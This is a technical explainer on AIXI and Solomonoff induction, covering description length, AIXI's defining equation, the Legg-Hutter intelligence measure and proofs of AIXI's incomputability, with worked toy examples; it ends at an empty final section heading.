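# AIXI: a short definition of maximal intelligence and its computable approximations

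## Background: agents, programs and the preference for short programs

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining sequential decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Sequential decision theory describes how to choose the actions that bring the most reward when their consequences are known. Solomonoff's theory, which he began to publish in 1960, describes how to forecast data from an unknown source. It favours explanations that fit into a short computer program, and it relies on an exact measure of simplicity. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and researchers use it mainly as a standard against which to compare agents that computers can run.

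### Agents and environments

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that exchange signals in numbered cycles. In each cycle the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation, which can be any kind of data, and a reward, which is a number. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. In chess, for example, the actions are moves, the observations are the opponent's replies, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 at all other times. Each observation and reward may depend on the whole history, so an action can have effects hundreds of cycles later.

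Suppose the environment is a box with two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 at every press. The right button gives nothing the first time and 1 every time after that. The better button depends on the horizon, the number of cycles over which rewards count. Over one cycle the left button is better, with a total reward of 0.5 against 0. Over two cycles the buttons tie at 1 each, and over three the right button is better, with 2 against 1.5.

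Discounting replaces this cut-off with weights that shrink over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward in the second cycle counts for 0.9 of the same reward in the first, and a reward in the third counts for 0.81. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, allow any series of non-negative weights with a finite sum, and they divide the weighted total of rewards by the sum of the remaining weights. The value of a policy then lies between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards do. On this scale, pressing left for ever is worth 0.5, and pressing right for ever is worth the discount factor, since the right button loses only the first cycle's share of the weight. The right button is therefore better for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, and the left is better for one with a factor of 0.4. A finite horizon is the case in which the weights drop to zero after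 the last cycle.

An agent that knows how the box works can find the best policy by searching. Each cycle multiplies the possible histories by six (two buttons times three possible rewards), so a policy for three cycles has to give an action for 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 histories. There are 2<sup>43</sup> such policies, almost nine trillion, most of which differ only on histories that this box never produces. The search is still finite, and Hutter remarks that assuming a known environment makes the problem trivial. The problem is hard when the agent does not know how the box works. If it presses the right button once and receives nothing, its history fits both the real box and a box whose right button never gives a reward. The agent needs some way to divide its belief among all the boxes that fit before it has evidence that separates them.

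### Programs and description length

Solomonoff treated every hypothesis as a computer program and believed shorter programs more. Making this exact requires a standard computer, and Alan Turing described one in 1936. His machine has an endless tape, a head that reads or writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines the next step. According to the Church–Turing thesis, for any fixed procedure a person could follow, there is a Turing machine that can carry it out. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Turing machines cover essentially every environment that science deals with, provided that they also have a source of random bits for quantum events.

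A universal Turing machine reads a coded description of any Turing machine, together with an input, and produces the output that machine would produce from that input. The coded description is a program, and an ordinary computer runs programs in the same way, within the limits of its memory. There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to code a description. The length of a program depends on the coding, so measuring it requires choosing one universal machine, called the reference machine.

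The description length of a string $x$, which mathematicians also call its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that makes the reference machine $U$ output $x$:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\,\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

A program can print a string of one million 1s with a loop and a counter. The number one million takes only 20 bits to write, so the description length is tiny compared with the string. For the record of a million coin tosses, in all likelihood no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole record. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of $n$ bits but fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> programs that are more than ten bits shorter than $n$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits. The phrase "a million coin tosses" is short, but it fits every such record, and a description has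 to identify one string.

A string can look random and still have a short description. The first million binary digits of π look like coin tosses at a glance, yet a short program computes them. A string's description length is small whenever a short rule generates it, even if nobody has noticed the rule.

Solomonoff set out the basic ideas in a report of November 1960, using description length as an auxiliary quantity in developing a theory of prediction (Gács and Vitányi, 2011, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*). Andrei Kolmogorov came to the idea of description length independently a few years later, through questions about randomness and information, and it is now named after him.

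### What happens when the machine changes

A definition that depends on an arbitrary choice of machine looks weak, and the invariance theorem limits the damage. Let A and B be two universal machines. Somebody writes, once, a program for A that translates and executes programs written for B. Call its length $c$. For any string at all, the shortest B-program with this translator in front of it is a program for A that outputs the same string. Therefore

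$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c$$

and the same argument with a translator in the other direction bounds the difference from the other side. The constant depends on the two machines and not on $x$. If the longer translator has 10,000 bits, the two machines can disagree by up to 10,000 bits about the million coin tosses, which is one per cent, and by up to 10,000 bits about a string with a fifty-bit program, which is everything. Description lengths are therefore informative about long and complicated objects. For short strings, a statement such as "this one takes 20 bits and that one 30" means little unless it names the machine.

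The constant can also be arbitrarily large. For any string, however irregular, there is a universal machine on which its description length is a single bit, because the string is built into the machine's rules. The theorem still holds, because a translator from that machine to an ordinary one must also contain the string. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a "philosophical nuisance" and ask for a "natural" machine, one without such biases. They suggest counting a machine as natural if some agreed machine has a short interpreter for it, but concede that nobody has agreed on such a machine and that picking the most natural one would be circular. Four years later, Leike and Hutter still listed the choice as a big open question.

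### Solomonoff's prediction method

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned a starting probability to a sequence of symbols from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. In its modern form the method uses a machine that prints from left to right, never erases, and need never stop. It takes the data so far, a string $x$ of zeros and ones, and runs every program. It throws out each program whose output does not begin with $x$. Each survivor gets a weight of 2 to the minus its length, so that one extra bit halves the weight. The forecast is then a weighted vote: the probability that the next bit is 1 is the weight of the survivors that print 1 next, divided by the weight of all the survivors that print anything next. In symbols, the total weight behind $x$ is

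$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

where the sum leaves out programs that merely add idle bits to a shorter one, and the forecast for 1 is $M(x1)$ divided by $M(x0) + M(x1)$.

The weights can be read as coin-toss probabilities. If a coin toss decides each bit of input, the chance of producing a particular ten-bit program is 2<sup>−10</sup>, so $M(x)$ is the chance that a universal machine with random input starts its output with $x$. Rathmanner and Hutter take this as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. They start by treating all programs of one large length as equally likely. A ten-bit program can be padded to that length in four times as many ways as a twelve-bit program, so shorter programs get more weight even though the starting assumption seemed to favour none. The result also depends on the earlier choice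 of reference machine, which determines which hypotheses have short programs.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the data so far are 0101 and that only these programs fit them:

| Program | Output | Length | Weight, in units of 1/8192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 01 repeated for ever | 10 bits | 8 |
| B | 0101, then 1 for ever | 12 bits | 2 |
| C | 010100 repeated for ever | 13 bits | 1 |

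Programs A and C print 0 next and B prints 1, so the forecast for 0 is 9/11, or 82 per cent. If the next bit is 0, B drops out. For the sixth bit, A prints 1 and C prints 0, which gives 1 a probability of 8/9, or 89 per cent. If that bit is 1, C drops out and only A remains. The real method never reaches certainty, because infinitely many longer programs still fit the data and some of them are about to deviate, but the combined weight of those about to deviate shrinks.

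### How many mistakes the method makes

In the toy case, the forecasts gave the wrong bit a probability of 2/11 and then 1/9, about 0.29 in total. An upper limit on this total can be calculated in advance from the true program's share of the original weight. The product of the probabilities that the forecasts gave to the actual bits can never fall below that share, because the true program never drops out. Here the product is 9/11 × 8/9 = 8/11, which is A's share. If a forecast gave the actual bit probability $p$, its error probability $1-p$ is at most $\ln(1/p)$. Adding these limits for the two forecasts gives $\ln(11/8)$, about 0.32.

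The full method works the same way. The weights sum to at most 1, and a true program of $k$ bits has a weight of 2<sup>−k</sup>, so the ceiling on the total error is $k \ln 2$, or about 0.69 for each bit of the program. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that if a computable infinite sequence has a self-delimiting description of $k$ bits (one that marks its own end), the error probabilities add up to at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant. Because this total is finite over an infinite sequence, the forecasts must converge on the truth.

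Suppose a predictor always guesses the more probable next bit. Whenever it is wrong, the bit that occurred had a probability of at most one half, so the surviving weight falls by at least half. Since that weight never falls below $2^{-k}$, the predictor makes at most $k$ wrong guesses in the whole infinite sequence, a limit that Leike and Hutter also give. If the rule takes a thousand bits to write down, the predictor makes at most a thousand mistakes.

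The limit on mistakes does not determine when they occur. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than $m$ bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than $m$ errors, and a predictor that runs only briefly may never benefit.

Many sources are partly random, so even a perfect forecaster keeps making mistakes. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his method's forecasts still approach the true probabilities whenever some program computes those probabilities. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are those of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The forecasts approach one half on the random bits and near certainty on the others. Noise slows the learning, however. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter considers a dealer who throws one of two dice, one mostly black and the other mostly white, and chooses between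 them by a hidden rule. A player stakes $3 a round and gets $5 back for each correct colour. Someone who knows the rule wins a third of a dollar per round on average. Hutter's bound implies that a player who starts without knowing the rule, and always names the colour that Solomonoff's method makes likelier, will be in profit after roughly 230 rounds for each bit of the rule's description, plus a constant, though the true figure may be lower.

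The guarantee is weaker when only part of a sequence follows a rule and no program describes the rest. In 00 11 00 00 11, every second bit copies the one before it, while the first bit of each pair can be anything. Labelling films as colour or black-and-white is a similar problem, because the labels follow a simple rule and the films do not. The error probabilities on the bits that such a pattern fixes go to zero. But Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some computable patterns the sum of these probabilities grows without limit, though very slowly, and only the sum of their squares stays finite. For rules that run within a fixed time limit, they prove a much better bound on the sum of squares, which grows polynomially instead of exponentially with the length of the rule's program.

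For a sequence that a program generates in full, changing the reference machine does little harm to prediction. The number of wrong guesses is limited by the description length of the sequence, and the invariance theorem says that a new machine changes this length by at most the length of a translator. A 10,000-bit translator raises the limit by at most 10,000 mistakes over the whole infinite sequence. Gács and Vitányi express this in terms of weights, showing that any string keeps at least 2<sup>−c</sup> times its previous total weight on the new machine, where $c$ is the translator's length. It also matters that the predictor's guesses don't affect the next bit, because each mistake then provides evidence against the programs that caused it. An agent such as AIXI can lose that evidence through its choice of actions, and Leike and Hutter proved that no invariance theorem holds for AIXI.

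## The definition of AIXI and what it claims

Solomonoff's method only makes forecasts, but an agent also has to choose actions. Hutter motivated his theory of agents by observing that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, because the rules specify every legal move and a program could search them all. Driving a car or surviving in nature would still not be trivial, because even stating these tasks exactly is a challenge. Hutter concluded that nobody had yet properly defined the problem of artificial intelligence, and he proposed AIXI as a possible definition.

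### The equation, from the inside out

AIXI dates from 2000, when Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, took the formula for the best agent in a known environment and put Solomonoff's weights in place of the known probabilities. He wrote the weighted mixture as ξ, the Greek letter xi, and called the agent AIξ or AIXI. A book of 2005 gives the full theory. The simplest version fits on one line, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes as follows:

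$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\text{length}(q)}$$

Here $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. The letters $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and an observation and its reward together form a percept. The program $q$ is a model of the environment. It runs on the reference machine $U$, reads the agent's actions and prints percepts.

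The sum on the far right covers one complete record of the agent's actions and percepts, from cycle 1 to cycle $m$. Everything before cycle $k$ is the actual history, and everything from cycle $k$ onwards is one imagined continuation. The sum adds up the weights of all programs that print exactly those percepts in response to exactly those actions. This is the total weight $M$ from Solomonoff's method, with the actions as an extra input. AIXI learns only by permanently excluding programs that get a past percept wrong. The programs are deterministic, but mixtures of them cover noisy environments. For instance, a box that tosses a coin in every cycle is a mixture of boxes that each follow a fixed list of tosses.

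The square brackets contain the total reward that the imagined continuation would bring from cycle $k$ to the end. It leaves out past rewards because no action can change them. Multiplying this total by the weight gives the continuation's contribution to the decision.

The alternating maxima and sums combine the contributions, starting from the last cycle. For each possible history up to that point and each possible last action, the final sum adds up the contributions of all possible last percepts, and the final maximum picks the action with the largest total. The calculation then moves back one cycle at a time until it reaches the action for cycle $k$, which the agent carries out. The maxima and sums have to alternate because the agent will know the percept of cycle $k$ before it chooses the action of cycle $k+1$. A chess program searches in much the same way, except that it assumes the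 opponent will make the most damaging reply, while AIXI averages over replies.

Hutter also showed that a search over whole policies defines the same agent. The search runs each policy against every program that fits the history, multiplies the future reward from each run by the program's weight, and adds up the results for each policy. The agent then acts on the policy with the largest sum. The search in the two-button box covered only one known environment, whereas AIXI's covers every program that fits the history.

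### A toy decision

Suppose that only three programs fit the history, that the agent has one cycle left, and that it can press left or right.

| Program | Length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |

Left is worth 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.0625. Right is worth 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.047, so AIXI presses left. The three weights add up to 11/64 instead of 1, so dividing these figures by 11/64 gives the expected rewards, which are 4/11 for left and 3/11 for right. The division cannot change which action scores higher, and Hutter's equation omits it. If the agent then makes an observation that contradicts X, left has an expected reward of 0 and right is certain to give a reward of 1.

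Whether such an observation is worth a cycle depends on how many cycles remain. Suppose the first press of left or right locks the box on that button permanently. A third button, look, earns nothing, locks nothing and switches on a light that is green under X and red under Y and Z. In units of 1/64, locking left earns 4 per cycle and locking right earns 3. Looking uses one cycle and then earns 7 in each later cycle, because the agent can lock left after a green light and right after a red one.

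| Cycles left | Lock left | Lock right | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 14 |

With three cycles left, AIXI looks first, although the equation has no separate term for exploration. It does so because the maximum over the second action comes after the sum over what the light might show, so the second action can depend on the light. An agent that had to fix all its actions in advance could not use the light and would lock left.

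### A score with AIXI at the top

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a measure of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares psychologists' definitions with their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities and do not specify which capacities it needs. Knowledge counts only if the agent can use it for some purpose, so a library does not count as intelligent.

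The mathematical version gives every policy $\pi$ a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum runs over all computable environments $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the description length of $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's expected total reward in $\mu$. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps the sum finite. The result is the policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence, which depends on the reference machine because description lengths do.

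AIXI gets the highest score by definition. A weighted sum of a policy's expected rewards in many environments equals its expected reward in the weighted mixture of those environments. AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward in the mixture, so no policy can have a higher weighted sum. The argument requires the agent and the score to use the same machine, the same weights and the same way of counting rewards, so an AIXI built on one machine may not be the best agent under a score built on another.

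In his earlier papers, Hutter compared policies in pairs. One policy counted as at least as intelligent as another if its expected future reward under the mixture was at least as high in every cycle and after every possible history. AIXI comes first in this ranking too, but it may be impossible to rank two other policies against each other, because each can do better after different histories. The Legg-Hutter score can compare any two policies because it assigns each one a number.

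"Maximal" therefore means best on one particular weighted average, not best in every environment or even in most of them. In the one-cycle toy decision, AIXI presses left and earns nothing under Y and Z, two of the three candidate programs, while a policy that always presses right does better in both. AIXI still has the highest average because X has 8/11 of the weight. With equal weights, pressing right would win, with an expected reward of 2/3 against 1/6 for pressing left.

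No agent can be best in every environment. Hutter proves this with a pair of environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle and action 0 leads to no reward at all. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Whichever action an agent chooses first, it can never earn any reward in one of the two environments. AIXI gives more weight to the environment with shorter programs and chooses the action that is right there.

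Learning by trial can also be very slow. Suppose that, as with a password, only one of 2<sup>20</sup> possible actions is right, and it gives a reward of 1 each time while the others give nothing. Whatever order an agent tries them in, there is an environment in which the right action comes last, after 1,048,575 failures. A wrong guess by Solomonoff's predictor removes at least half of the surviving weight, but a wrong password removes only one candidate. Hutter does not count this against AIXI, because no agent without prior knowledge of the password can avoid it. But the strong guarantees for prediction do not carry over to agents, so he had to look for weaker ones. In 2003 he wrote "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", meaning that no program could solve problems or learn significantly faster, and he labelled the sentence a claim, not a theorem.

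*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also objects to the weights. It supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the formula. Legg and Hutter had defended the razor by saying that preferring the simplest consistent hypothesis is "generally considered the rational and intelligent thing to do". That is a weak defence for a choice that decides the outcome, as the toy decision shows. However, equal weights are possible with three environments but not with infinitely many, so any score of this kind has to favour some environments over others. The objection would be stronger if it came with an alternative to weighting by simplicity.

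### What the equation leaves open

In 2000 Hutter called his theory "parameterless". *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) more accurately calls AIXI "nearly parameter-free", since someone must still choose a finite set of actions, a finite set of percepts, a universal machine and a large finite lifetime. According to Hutter, these choices determine all of AIXI's actions, and "any reasonable" universal machine will do.

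In 2003 Hutter thought that the horizon was the only significantly arbitrary part of AIXI's definition. As with the two-button box, the best choice can depend on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter note that a discount factor of 0.95 makes an agent plan about 20 cycles ahead, and that any such limit will be too short for some task. A horizon of 5 is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

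Removing the limit does not work either. Hutter imagines an environment in which $s$ consecutive days of work earn $s^2$ days of holiday, and only the holidays bring reward. An agent with a life of 110 days should work for 10 and rest for 100. An agent with an endless life can always do better by working one more day before it stops, so it never stops and receives no reward. This happens even if the agent knows the environment perfectly. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a horizon by capping the total reward at 1, which in effect builds the preference for earlier or later rewards into each environment. Hutter was unsure whether the horizon was a marginal detail, provided that it was long and simple to describe, or a central problem for planning.

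The reference machine determines which programs are short, and Hutter does not define "reasonable". *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) uses a small example to show how a code determines a belief. A box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A binary code that first separates fruit from vegetables gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the apple and the orange 1/4 each. A code with one letter for each object gives all three 1/3. Neither code contains evidence about what is in the box. Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI depends only slightly on the reference machine, but his later work with Leike overturned that view.

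The effect of the action and percept sets is more obvious. Without the look button, the agent in the toy decision locks left whatever its lifetime. Hutter expects no bias if the sets are simple enough, for example all strings of 65,536 bits, though sets of this size make the search in the equation even larger. Ties also need a rule. If left gave 0.375 under X instead of 0.5, both buttons would be worth exactly 3/64, and the equation would not determine which to press. Hutter suggests taking the first in alphabetical order. This rule doesn't change the expected reward under the mixture, but it can greatly change the reward the agent actually receives, since left would give 0.375 or nothing and right would give 1 or nothing.

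Some programs print a few percepts and then stop printing. Hutter's equation counts only programs that print percepts all the way to cycle $m$, so it leaves out any reward the others give before they stop. Other versions of AIXI count that reward and treat the silence afterwards as death, with a reward of zero from then on. Wyeth and Hutter describe an example in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a one-in-two chance each time of ending the interaction. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive cycles, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Another method, which goes back to Solomonoff, ignores programs that have stopped and rescales the rest. Action 2 is then worth 2, which makes it the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program's silence should mean death, and they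 also examine a reading in which silence means only that the agent does not know what comes next.

### A short definition and a short program

AIXI has a one-line definition, but no program of any length computes it. Perfect chess, by contrast, has both a short definition and a short program. A few pages of code could encode the rules and search every continuation, and the program would eventually finish, though far too late to be useful. Hutter acknowledged from the start that his definition was not a program. In a footnote from 2000, he explains that by a "formal" solution he means a rigorous definition that picks out one answer, and in his course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he describes the goal as a "mathematical (not computational) definition" of general intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score is also incomputable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*,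 Legg and Veness (2011) note that a computer can only approach the score's value in the limit, which makes it hard to build a practical test from it.

To defend the idea that one line can describe intelligence, Hutter points to other simple rules that have complicated results. Repeating the step $z \to z^2 + c$ produces endlessly detailed fractals, and much of chemistry follows from a compact physical theory. The fractal comparison supports only part of his case, because a home computer can run that rule and draw the picture, while nobody can run AIXI to see whether creativity or logical reasoning appears. Hutter argues that AIXI has most of a long list of such abilities. Planning is built in, because the alternating maxima and sums are a planning procedure. Most of the others would have to emerge, and he concedes that most of his claims about them still need proof.

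The definition also leaves open what counts as good driving. The mixture over programs replaces the missing rule book, since it covers every computable way a road might behave. In Hutter's framework the agent receives its goal separately, as a stream of rewards, which are easy to set for chess. For a car, somebody has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a scratched door, and AIXI would pursue whatever earned the most reward under that choice. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to agents that value whole histories directly instead of adding up rewards. This gives a designer more ways to express a goal, but the designer still has to choose it.

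## Why no program can compute AIXI

To choose an action, AIXI needs the total weight of all the programs that reproduce the history and continue it in a given way. A computer can run each program and discard it at the first wrong percept, but some programs run for hours without printing anything. Such a program may be about to print the right percept or may be stuck in an endless loop, and however long the computer waits, it may never find out which.

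### Programs that have not printed yet

Telling these cases apart is called the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general test can do it. Suppose a test could correctly determine whether any program ever stops. Somebody could then write a program that runs this test on itself and does the opposite, looping forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "loops". The result would be wrong either way, so no such test exists. Wyeth and Hutter note a related limit, that no algorithm can remove from the mixture the programs that will eventually stop predicting.

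A computer can still approximate the weights. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a total once that program has printed the string $x$. The total can only rise, so it is always a lower bound on $M(x)$.

A forecast is harder to approximate because it is a ratio of two such totals, and a ratio can rise or fall. In the toy case, programs A, B and C have weights 8, 2 and 1. If B prints 1 as its fifth bit after a second, A prints 0 after a day and C prints 0 after a year, the forecast for 1 starts at 100 per cent, then falls to 20 per cent and then to 18 per cent. A short program that prints 1 even later could raise it again.

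### The proof that AIXI is incomputable

The failure of one procedure does not rule out a cleverer one. To rule out all of them, assume that some program computes Solomonoff's forecasts. Another program can then run it and always print a bit to which the forecast gave a probability of at most one half. The forecasts would then fail at every bit of a sequence that a program of some length $k$ prints, although they can fail at most $k$ times on such a sequence. The assumption is therefore false. (Legg used a similar construction to show that a powerful computable predictor cannot be simple.)

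Leike and Hutter (2015) apply the idea to agents in *On the Computability of AIXI*. If a program computed AIXI's policy, an environment could run that program too. It could give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so its expected value falls towards 0. But deviating always has an expected value of at least $w$, and AIXI chooses actions with the highest expected value, so its own expected value can never fall below $w$. This contradiction arises on every reference machine.

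### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable tasks are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions by how many times their exact statement switches between "there is" and "for every". "Does this program ever stop?" needs only "there is a step at which it stops". "Does this program keep printing forever?" needs both, because for every number $n$ there must be a step by which it has printed $n$ symbols.

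| Level | Example | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta^0_1$, computable | Does this program stop within a million steps? | Give the right answer and finish |
| $\Sigma^0_1$ | Does this program ever stop? | Confirm a yes but not always a no |
| $\Delta^0_2$, limit-computable | Of these hundred programs, does an odd number ever stop? | Give answers that eventually settle on the right one |
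| $\Pi^0_2$ | Does this program keep printing for ever? | Give answers that, for some programs, never settle on the right one |

For the hundred programs, a computer can run them all and report whether the number that have stopped so far is odd. Its answer changes at most a hundred times and is eventually right, but nobody knows when the last change has happened. The levels continue to $\Delta^0_3$, $\Delta^0_4$ and beyond. A machine with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question about ordinary programs, could compute everything in $\Delta^0_2$. Reaching $\Delta^0_3$ takes a stronger oracle, one that answers halting questions about machines that have the first oracle. A task is hard for a level if a solution to it would let us answer every question at that level.

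### Ties between actions

The value of an action under AIXI's mixture is limit-computable if every reward received counts towards it. In the toy decision, left was worth 0.0625 and right about 0.047, so a program's estimate for left would eventually stay above its estimate for right, and its choice would settle. In the variant where both buttons are worth exactly 3/64, the higher estimate could keep switching between them forever. Either button is a correct choice in a tie, but detecting the tie is difficult.

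Leike and Hutter use ties between actions to prove that finding an optimal policy can be $\Pi^0_2$-hard. Suppose, for example, that we want to know whether a given program prints for ever. The agent learns which program it is and chooses between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. The conditional action gives the same reward in environment number $i$ if the program eventually prints at least $i$ symbols, and otherwise gives no reward. The agent faces a mixture of all these environments, each with a positive weight, so the actions tie exactly when the program prints for ever. An optimal agent that prefers the conditional action in ties therefore chooses it exactly when the program prints for ever.

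That proof concerns one specially designed environment. For AIXI's own mixture, with every reward counted, the paper proves an upper bound of $\Delta^0_3$. It also proves that, on one specially designed reference machine, AIXI's choices can be used to solve the halting problem. A limit-computable procedure can solve the halting problem too, so these bounds do not settle whether exact AIXI is limit-computable when every reward is counted. The paper's abstract nevertheless says, without qualification, that it is not.

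The problem with ties disappears if the agent accepts a small loss. A program can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by a fixed margin, say 0.01. Once the estimates have nearly settled, each further switch must improve the choice, so there can be only finitely many. Smaller margins for later cycles keep the total loss below any chosen ε. Leike and Hutter prove that such an ε-optimal policy, whose value is always within ε of the best, is limit-computable for AIXI even with an infinite horizon. The permitted loss can also shrink to zero over time at any computable rate.

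Finding a nearly optimal policy is still undecidable, meaning that no program can do it in every case. In another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the history again identifies a program, and the agent chooses between a reward of 1/2 in every cycle and a gamble. If it gambles, the environment runs the program. The agent then receives a reward of 1 in every cycle if the program stops, and the environment produces no further output if it does not. The reference machine gives this environment so much weight that the better action's value is higher by at least 1/8. Any policy within 1/9 of the optimum therefore has to choose correctly, and its choices solve the halting problem.

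A known environment that always produces another percept is much easier to handle. With a computable discount, a program can ignore all cycles after the point where the remaining rewards are worth less than ε/2 and search the earlier ones, as in the two-button box. The search is finite and predictable in length, and its answer is nearly optimal.

### Two ways of counting rewards

Hutter's one-line equation ignores the rewards of programs that later stop printing. His 2005 book does the same over an infinite horizon, so only histories that continue forever count. Leike and Hutter call this the iterative value. Their alternative, the recursive value, includes every reward received.

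Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops, and another gives a reward of 0.01, after which the environment runs forever with no further reward. The first action has the higher recursive value, but the second has the higher iterative value, because the iterative value leaves out rewards from histories that end. An agent that uses the iterative value therefore fails to maximise expected reward, and Leike and Hutter describe the recursive value as "arguably the correct one".

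The choice also changes the level of incomputability. With the recursive value and rewards that are never negative, a longer horizon can only add to the sum, so a program can approximate the sum from below. With the iterative value, if an environment program stops producing output in cycle 1,000, the rewards it gave in the first 999 cycles no longer count, so the sum can fall at any later horizon. The table gives the levels that Leike and Hutter prove sufficient for an infinite horizon.

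| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Known environment that never stops | $\Delta^0_2$ | $\Delta^0_1$, computable |
| AIXI with the recursive value | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$, limit-computable |
| AIXI with the iterative value | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |

For some reference machines, the last entry cannot be lowered to $\Delta^0_2$, because a nearly optimal policy for the iterative value is $\Pi^0_2$-hard. With a fixed finite lifetime, this extra difficulty disappears and both values give the same levels.

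### Answers that settle without warning

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit-computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approach one that isn't, and such an ideal would be useless as a guide to practical research. Nearly optimal AIXI with the recursive value meets this condition. A limit-computable procedure is an anytime algorithm, meaning you can stop it at any moment and take its current answer, which will be right or close to right after a long enough run.

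It is unknown how long the procedure must run before its answer settles. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) defines a limit-computable number as the limit of a computable sequence of fractions, "with no computable rate of convergence required". If a program could calculate a bound on the settling time, a computer could run the procedure for that long and read off the answer, so the policy would be computable. On the reference machine with the 1/2 reward and the gamble, computing the policy would solve the halting problem. So for any computable function of the history's length, the settling time on that machine must exceed it for some histories. A designer who stops the procedure after a billion steps has an action to carry out but no estimate of how wrong it may be.

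### A table that comes close to AIXI

Computable policies can still come as close as desired to AIXI's Legg-Hutter score. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table in their paper on bad universal priors. They choose $k$ large enough that the rewards after cycle $k$ carry less than ε of the total weight. The table stores AIXI's action for every history up to that point, and afterwards the policy repeats one arbitrary action. The policy agrees with AIXI for $k$ cycles, so their values differ by less than ε in every environment. It is computable because the table is finite.

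The size of the table depends on the discount factor and the number of possible percepts. Suppose the two-button box has three possible rewards and no other observations, and ε is 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.4, a table covering three cycles is enough, because later rewards carry only 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or 6.4 per cent, of the weight. AIXI's earlier actions are fixed and only the percepts vary, so the table needs one entry for the first cycle, three for the second and nine for the third, a total of 13 one-bit entries. With a discount factor of 0.9, the table has to cover 22 cycles.

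| Discount factor | Possible percepts | Cycles stored | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 22 | about 15.7 billion |
| 0.9 | 256 | 22 | about 4 × 10<sup>50</sup> |

There are 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, ways to fill the 13-bit table. A person could write out a program for each, and at least one would score within 0.1 of AIXI, but the proof gives no method for identifying it. The table can be this small because the score depends so little on later behaviour. A policy that always presses left from the fourth cycle onwards loses almost no score, even in a box where pressing right would by then give a reward of 1 every time.

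For any fixed lifetime, AIXI's entire policy fits into a finite table and is therefore computable. AIXI is incomputable in the sense that no single program computes its policy for all lifetimes, or for all histories of an endless life. Hutter's AIXItl, by contrast, has an explicit search procedure that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers.

### Worlds that contain another AIXI

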